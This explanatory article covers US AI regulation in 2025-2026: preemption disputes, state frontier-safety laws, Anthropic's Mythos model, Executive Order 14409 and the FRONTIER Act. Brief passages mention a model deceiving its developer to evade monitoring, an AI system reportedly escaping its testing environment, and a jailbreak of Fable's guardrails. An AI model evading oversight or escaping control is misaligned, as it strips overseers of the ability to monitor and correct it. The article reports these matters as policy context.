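# Trump's August 2026 claim that Congress would regulate the AI industry out of business

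## Federal and state AI rules before the summer of 2026

On 7 August 2026 Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, published an interview in which President Donald Trump said that Congress wanted to regulate the artificial intelligence (AI) industry "out of business". Rozen (2026) relayed the remark for Reuters the same day in *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’*. The remark needs some explaining because Trump's own Republican Party held both houses of Congress at the time, and he had been asking Congress for an AI law since November 2025.

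### Statutes, orders and standards

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress have passed and the president has signed. It can require private companies to act and fine them if they refuse, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can tell an agency how to use powers that a statute already grants, but it cannot by itself create duties for companies, and the next president can cancel it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI had to rely on a 1950 statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and President Donald Trump canceled the order when he succeeded Biden.

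A voluntary standard is weaker still, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. It is usually a technical document, often from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is also voluntary for developers. It asks them to let the government test certain models before release.

Most bills never become law, and those that do move slowly. After a member introduces a bill, a committee can hold hearings on it, rewrite it and send it to the full chamber, or take no action, which is what usually happens. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held fewer than 60 seats. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

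Republicans therefore needed Democratic votes in the Senate to pass AI legislation, as AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) pointed out in March. A bill Trump disliked could become law only with a very large majority from both parties.

### Trump's policy from January 2025 to March 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the earliest of the second-term AI actions listed in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025). Discussing the repeal eleven months later, he described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". He made a similar charge against Congress in August 2026.

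State legislatures had meanwhile begun to write their own AI laws, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was an attempt at federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also displace state law across a whole field, even if it puts little in its place. The bill was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have kept the moratorium without Democratic votes.

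On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget reconciliation bill. Insurance Journal (2025) named Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the one senator who voted to keep it. Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington offered the amendment. According to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the moratorium. Cantwell said it held $42 billion in broadband grants hostage, but Insurance Journal reported that the Senate version would only have denied states that regulate AI access to a new $500 million fund.

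The 99-1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Blackburn had earlier agreed with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts that the deal fell apart during the overnight voting. Once the provision was certain to fail, its supporters voted against it too, evidently including Cruz, since Tillis cast the only vote the other way. The result was still a defeat for the White House within its own party. Its technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had backed the pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and so had Microsoft and Meta.

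Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, classes the plan as high-level strategy in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, and contrasts it with the explicit requests to Congress that followed in 2026. In November Trump appealed to Congress again. He called for "one Federal Standard" in a social media post and suggested attaching it to the annual defense bill, Sullivan reported in *Trump urges Congress to block state-level AI regulation*. One version then under discussion would have exempted companies from state laws for up to five years if they accepted federal standards on transparency and child safety.

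No such law arrived, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prints in full. The order attacks state AI laws from several directions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge them in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and deny the states on it part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
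- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The order voids no state law, though news reports often described it as an order to block state regulation. A state willing to defend its statute in court and forgo some federal money could keep enforcing it, and only a court or Congress could override the statute. Trump acknowledged this in the text, which describes these steps as a stopgap until a national standard exists and directs two advisers to draft a proposal for one.

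The White House published that proposal on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is four pages long and not binding, as the lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) pointed out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The White House asked Congress to protect children who use AI services, shield households from the electricity costs of data centers, leave the copyright dispute over training data to the courts, and stop federal agencies from pressing AI companies to censor content. For the most capable systems, usually called frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and plan for any concerns, in consultation with the developers. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to preempt state AI laws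 that impose "undue burdens".

The White House's March 2026 framework would place few duties on AI developers. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, an opinion piece opposed to the plan, finds duties only in the area of child safety and notes that the framework does not require safety evaluations before a frontier model's release. Trump was therefore mostly asking Congress for a law that would remove rules. The accompanying announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), referred to legislation "that the President can sign", and the framework is the best guide to what that meant in March.

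### Why preemption splits both parties

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once. The argument for it is that an AI model is the same product in every state, fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. Trump added that overregulation by the states would let China catch up. The free-market R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warns that, without a federal law, the strictest states, chiefly California and New York, will set policy for everyone.

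Many Republicans were unpersuaded by the White House, and the most stubborn were state legislators. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* describes how a transparency bill from Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google employee, died without a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it unfixable. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she would welcome a strong federal law but that states had to keep their powers until one existed. These arguments are about federalism and children's safety online, and they do not depend on support for regulation in general. Republican voters were not obviously on the White House's side either. NPR cites Vanderbilt University polling in which more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating AI.

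Democrats disagree largely over what they would want in return for giving up state AI laws. Cantwell fought the moratorium and in the same statement welcomed work on a national framework. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, objected in March that the White House plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Democrats who think this way might accept a demanding federal law in place of state laws, while others would rather keep existing state laws than rely on Congress.

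Drafting the law is also hard because "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption statutes, according to Just Security. The White House took the phrase from constitutional cases on interstate commerce, where judges weigh a state law's burden against its local benefits, but left out that weighing. The framework would spare state laws of general application, such as those against fraud, as well as zoning and a state's own purchases of AI. It would bar all state regulation of AI development, including the laws that mattered most to the large AI companies. According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), Congress would find it "incredibly hard" to pass anything like the plan, even under Republican control.

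### The state laws that filled the gap

By July 2026 three states had passed very similar frontier safety laws. California passed the first, SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that build such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or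 nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how it tests for these risks, what it does about them and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. The company writes the framework itself, and the state can fine it for not following it. With each new model, the company also publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments, and about every three months it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it releases a model or sets a safety level that a model must reach.

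Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The term covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers need not report a break-in that hurts nobody, does modest damage and involves no such deception.

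| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports due | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
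| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's starting date comes from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's terms come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois column follows Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

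New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines on this scale do not close companies, although repeated violations would add up, and staff time and outside auditors also cost money.

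Laws in three states effectively reached nearly the whole country. Lawmakers estimated that these states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Leading developers are unlikely to build a separate model for the other 47. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. A federal bill that merely copied the states' requirements would therefore add little to what the largest companies already had to do or were preparing for.

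The state laws also provide for compliance through federal standards. California and New York can each let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois has a broader provision of this kind, but federal rules qualify only if they include independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of 23 July 2026, would require such audits.

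## How the White House came to review AI models, April to July 2026

The White House's March 2026 framework placed almost no demands on the companies that build frontier models. On 7 April, eighteen days after its publication, the developer Anthropic announced a model that it would not release to the public because the model was skilled at breaking into computers. By early June, Trump had signed an order asking companies to let the government examine such models before release.

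### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

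The same skill helps people repair software or attack it. Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix their systems before other developers built equally capable models. It planned to release such models more widely only once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic was describing its own product, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had long accused the company of frightening people to get rules that suited it. But the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them, so at least those flaws were real.

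On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Ten days later, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was going to question Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model.

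The government now needed help from a company it had just tried to expel from its systems. Anthropic had turned down a Pentagon contract because the contract did not explicitly forbid using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", treatment that Axios (2026) described as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepted a contract that allowed "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026) writes in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Trump called the people at Anthropic "leftwing nut jobs" during the dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, still kept working with Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

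### Bannon's letter and the cancelled signing

Until Mythos, the administration had treated talk of AI safety mostly as an obstacle to beating China. It had even dropped "safety" from the name of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After Mythos, officials began using the word themselves, according to Shivaram's NPR report *Trump cancels AI executive order signing* (2026). In early May, CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

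A company that lets CAISI test a model still decides whether to release it. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first term who hosts a popular podcast, wanted the government to make that decision. In May he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported the letter on 18 May. Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter, which compares the most powerful AI systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, both of which the government strictly controls. Its signers objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public.

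Most people in the White House disagreed. According to Axios, the prevailing view was that the United States would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval.

Bannon's side had some evidence that Republican voters agreed with it. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Fortune (2026) reported on 22 May, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The 87 percent figure probably overstates support, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and few people will tell a pollster that the government should be powerless against a national security threat. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that Shivaram cited, which asked a more neutral question,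 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office, but he called it off. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune credited tech billionaires with changing his mind. The order would only have asked companies to cooperate, so the objection cannot have been to compulsory approval. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for university technology staff, identifies the length of the review as the main difference between the draft and the final version. The draft asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, industry representatives complained that this would slow their releases, and the final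 version reduced the period to 30 days. If lobbying produced the change, it shortened a voluntary review by 60 days.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed the revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Much of it requires agencies to better defend the government's own computers against AI-assisted attacks. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Only the third section deals with the release of new models.

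That section applies to "covered frontier models", which the order doesn't define. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as covered. Developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered, whereas they can check for themselves whether they meet the computing threshold in the state laws. Hacking ability is the only test, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the review.

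The same agencies had to design the review with the developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. EDUCAUSE instead describes this as a period before public release. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not name the agency that would test a submitted model. It gives no role of its own to CAISI, which had the most experience of testing models with their developers, and only requires the agencies to consult CAISI's parent, NIST.

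The order sets no consequences for a model that does badly. The government can tell the developer what it found, but the developer need not fix the problem, delay the release or inform anyone else. Trump also specified that the section should not be read as permitting any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can therefore choose not to ask whether its model is covered, refuse to hand it over, or hand it over and then release it against the government's advice. If a company cooperates, the government gets early warning, which gives it and the trusted partners time to repair their own systems.

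The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests by law. Bannon and his allies had asked for a compulsory review but did not get one. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* nonetheless calls the order the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI, and says taking part may become an industry norm.

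Fortune (2026) reported on 5 June that, in the week of the signing, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight and joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards. According to the same article, Republican lawmakers had repeatedly tried to introduce bills on AI-related job losses and child safety, and the White House had rebuffed them each time.

### The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic

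Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used compulsion. By then Anthropic had two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos for wider commercial use, with guardrails meant to keep customers from using its full hacking abilities. Someone found a jailbreak, or a way around those guardrails. According to the consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon reportedly sent the administration a report on the jailbreak, which raised White House fears that China could get access to the model. Trump later said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned Anthropic in. He named no company, but Amazon fits the description because it has invested in Anthropic and develops its own AI models.

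The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei refused, and Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision", according to a Politico story that Kahn relays. The Commerce Department then turned to export controls, which let the government require a license before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners. The department told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. On 12 June the company switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

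The June executive order did not prevent this. Its ban on compulsory licensing covers only actions under the section on model releases, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Trump had promised not to turn the voluntary review into a licensing system, but he had made no such promise about the export laws.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only some of Mythos's abilities and did not defeat all of Fable's guardrails. More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter calling for the controls to end, arguing that other AI models already offered the same capabilities and that defenders needed tools that scan code for flaws. That is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but it does not make the jailbreak harmless. Officials replied, in remarks Kahn quotes from Politico, that a company that says its product might destroy the world should expect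 the government to get involved.

The Commerce Department told Anthropic on 26 June that it would relax the controls on Mythos, and it lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after the company strengthened the guardrails. For more than two weeks in June, Anthropic had needed federal permission for every foreign user, which was stricter than anything in the state frontier laws. Kahn considers the restriction and the Pentagon's label potentially existential risks to the company. Both came from the executive branch, and Congress had passed no law regulating frontier models.

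### GPT-5.6 and the unfinished standards

OpenAI was more accommodating, announcing on 26 June that it would delay the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. For about two weeks, only a small group of government-approved partners could use the model while CAISI did more safety tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in three versions. A White House official denied giving a "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

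That was legally correct. But OpenAI agreed to wait after its closest rival had lost two models for refusing a similar request. A company in that position could reasonably worry that refusing would have consequences. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary review. One case is not enough to establish how much pressure OpenAI felt, and the company may have had its own reasons to be cautious about a model with strong hacking abilities.

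The GPT-5.6 preview also ran before the formal review process existed. Trump's order had set a deadline of 1 August for creating that process. The Financial Times reported on 1 July that the White House was in "advanced talks" with developers about voluntary standards, and The Information reported on 27 July that developers were commenting on a draft. The public had seen no draft by the end of July, so outsiders could not tell what a company would be agreeing to. Officials met developers on 4 August. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job, and the head of its parent institute took over temporarily.

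The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse was further along. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury leads it, with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. When AI models find flaws in software, Gold Eagle is supposed to help government agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies confirm them, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. That could matter a good deal if models keep finding thousands of flaws. But joining is voluntary, and Gold Eagle places no duties on the companies that build the models.

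On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a more ambitious idea, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry. Lau and colleagues write that it would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules for them, inspects their books, runs the exams that brokers must pass, and can fine a firm or expel it, which in practice ends the firm's business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

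People who favor this arrangement say that an industry body can hire specialists and update its rules faster than a government agency can. Critics usually object that firms gain too much influence over their own regulator. Applying the model to AI also raises a legal difficulty, because FINRA's power to punish firms comes from federal securities law, which makes membership compulsory. An executive order could encourage AI companies to form a similar body, but it could not make them join or stop an expelled company from selling its models. A regulator with FINRA's powers would need an act of Congress, and it would be hard to reconcile with the March framework's opposition to a new rulemaking body.

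### What Trump said about AI rules

Trump's remarks over these months were more favorable to some kind of government control than his administration's earlier policy, but vague. In a Fox Business interview broadcast on 15 April and transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026), Bartiromo asked him about the emergency meeting with the banks. Trump said that the threat from Mythos was "not systemic", but conceded that such technology could "probably" undermine confidence in the banking system in a worst case. Bartiromo then asked whether the government should have safeguards, perhaps a kill switch for some AI agents. "There should be", he answered, and immediately turned to the American lead over China. He did not say who should build such a switch or whether a law should require it.

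On 21 May he cited that lead as his reason for not signing the order. The version he signed on 2 June opens with the statement that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it also asks companies for access to their most capable models.

In an interview that Axios published on 19 June, after the action against Anthropic, Marc Caputo asked Trump whether he saw the company and Amodei as a threat to national security. Trump replied, "Not now, but a week ago, maybe." Axios reported that he had considered Anthropic a threat, while Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) emphasized his current view in its headline. Both readings are fair. Trump also praised Amodei for responding quickly and said, without naming an offense, that people could go to prison "immediately" for such things.

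Caputo also asked Trump whether he would use the Defense Production Act, the law Biden's AI order relied on, to regulate or control AI. Trump replied, "I would, but I'm not sure I have to do that." He said that AI's benefits far outweighed its harms and that the government would find the harms and stop them.

Trump came closest to stating a general position on 2 July, in an Oval Office interview with CNBC (2026). When Joe Kernen asked about Chinese competition and possible new restrictions on technology, Trump said, "You need some guard rails, but you want to do as little as possible". He added that when the government sees a "bad player", it stops that player "quickly and effectively", and that it had recently done so. He did not name the player, but the description fits Anthropic.

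This policy favors stepping in case by case over writing rules in advance. Companies have few standing duties under it, but they cannot predict what will prompt the government to act against them, as Anthropic found in June. Trump did not complain about Congress when he discussed AI in any of the three interviews.

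## The AI bills introduced in June and July 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which he used to ask AI companies to cooperate with the government. On 4 June, six members of the House of Representatives published a draft law that would have placed binding duties on those companies. The same six members turned part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. That week, a Democratic senator introduced the Secure AI Development Act, and two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

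### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act and released it as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

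DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists four titles in the 269-page draft, of which only the first covered frontier models. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. They would have funded AI teaching in schools and required the Labor Department to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The law firm McGuireWoods told clients in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that the frontier rules would not apply to most companies that merely use AI.

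The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) set rules for frontier developers that stayed close to California's SB 53. The rules applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year. These companies would have to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, an audit that California does not require.

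In return, the draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, applied their general laws to AI companies and heard ordinary lawsuits. Trahan's office named two California laws among those affected, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). One requires developers to disclose their training data. The other deals with watermarks on AI-generated content, and the draft would have overridden only part of it.

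The federal transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since large developers would have had a year to publish their first frameworks, those duties might have been in force for only two years, while the ban on state laws would have lasted three. Houchin presented the expiry date as a strength because it would make Congress revisit the subject.

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft within hours, saying in a complaint McGuireWoods quotes in part that it did not match the size of the problem. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that the federal rules on offer were no reason to stop states from writing their own, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026). Mollenkamp reported for Roll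 Call that Trahan had drawn significant criticism over preemption before the draft appeared.

The House draft also faced opposition from the other direction. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee because some in industry and in Congress opposed it.

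### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The six sponsors introduced a much shorter bill seven weeks later. It kept the draft's approach to frontier models but changed most of the numbers, and it left out the titles on jobs, cybersecurity and research. Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

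The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, and sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It needs no minimum revenue.
- A large frontier developer has had gross revenue above $50 million over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period.
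- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, again over 36 months.

Companies count their affiliates' revenue and spending with their own. They must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a tier. The duties accumulate, so a very large developer has to do everything required of the smaller ones.

The June draft and July's FRONTIER Act both use a $50 million revenue threshold. In the draft, it applied to a single year's revenue and was the minimum for having any duties. In the FRONTIER Act, it applies to three years' revenue and is only one of the two parts of the test for a large developer. The draft's $500 million figure does not appear in the FRONTIER Act.

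The change matters most for young companies, which often spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $1 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the June draft or the state laws. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years would be a large developer under the June draft and the state laws, but not under the FRONTIER Act. Franklin said that tying the duties to AI spending would spare smaller innovators.

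The Commerce Department could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but it could not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Almost every duty in the bill concerns catastrophic risk. The bill defines this risk nearly as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. It adds cyber weapons to the states' list of weapons, and it counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition leaves out most of the harms people complain about in AI products, such as bias, lost jobs and bad advice to teenagers.

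The lightest tier of duties applies to all frontier developers. A developer that releases a new or substantially changed model must publish a report, usually called a model card. The report gives the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and send the Commerce Department the full version. It may not knowingly make false statements in the report.

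All frontier developers must also tell the department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, critical safety incidents include any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control, even if it harms nobody, while the state laws include theft of weights or loss of control only when it kills or injures someone.

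The bill does not define "loss of control." When Houchin introduced it with her colleagues, she said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such an escape looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but a developer could argue that it kept control of the model because it could still switch it off.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, starting a year after the bill becomes law. The framework would cover much the same topics as those required by state laws, which let each company decide how strict its framework is. The bill would direct a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to issue minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. In March, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The power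 to write these rules would be new, though the sponsors could reply that the Commerce Department already exists.

Each large developer must also pay an outside auditor to check each year whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor needs no license but must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in the company, and its payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. About every three months, the company must also send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

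Finally, a large developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model unless it has filed an annual disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, contacts and main owners. Although the requirement sounds like a license, the bill gives the under secretary no power to reject a company because its models seem dangerous.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

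An audit of whether a company has followed its framework would not catch weaknesses in the framework itself. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds a second outside check by an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The June draft had required every company with revenue above $500 million to use licensed auditors, who would have done both checks.

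The verifier judges whether the company's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. This cost-benefit test is hard to apply because a verifier would have to compare, for example, the value of faster drug research with a small chance that the same model helps someone make a biological weapon. The bill gives no method for doing this and leaves each verifier to propose its own when it applies for a license.

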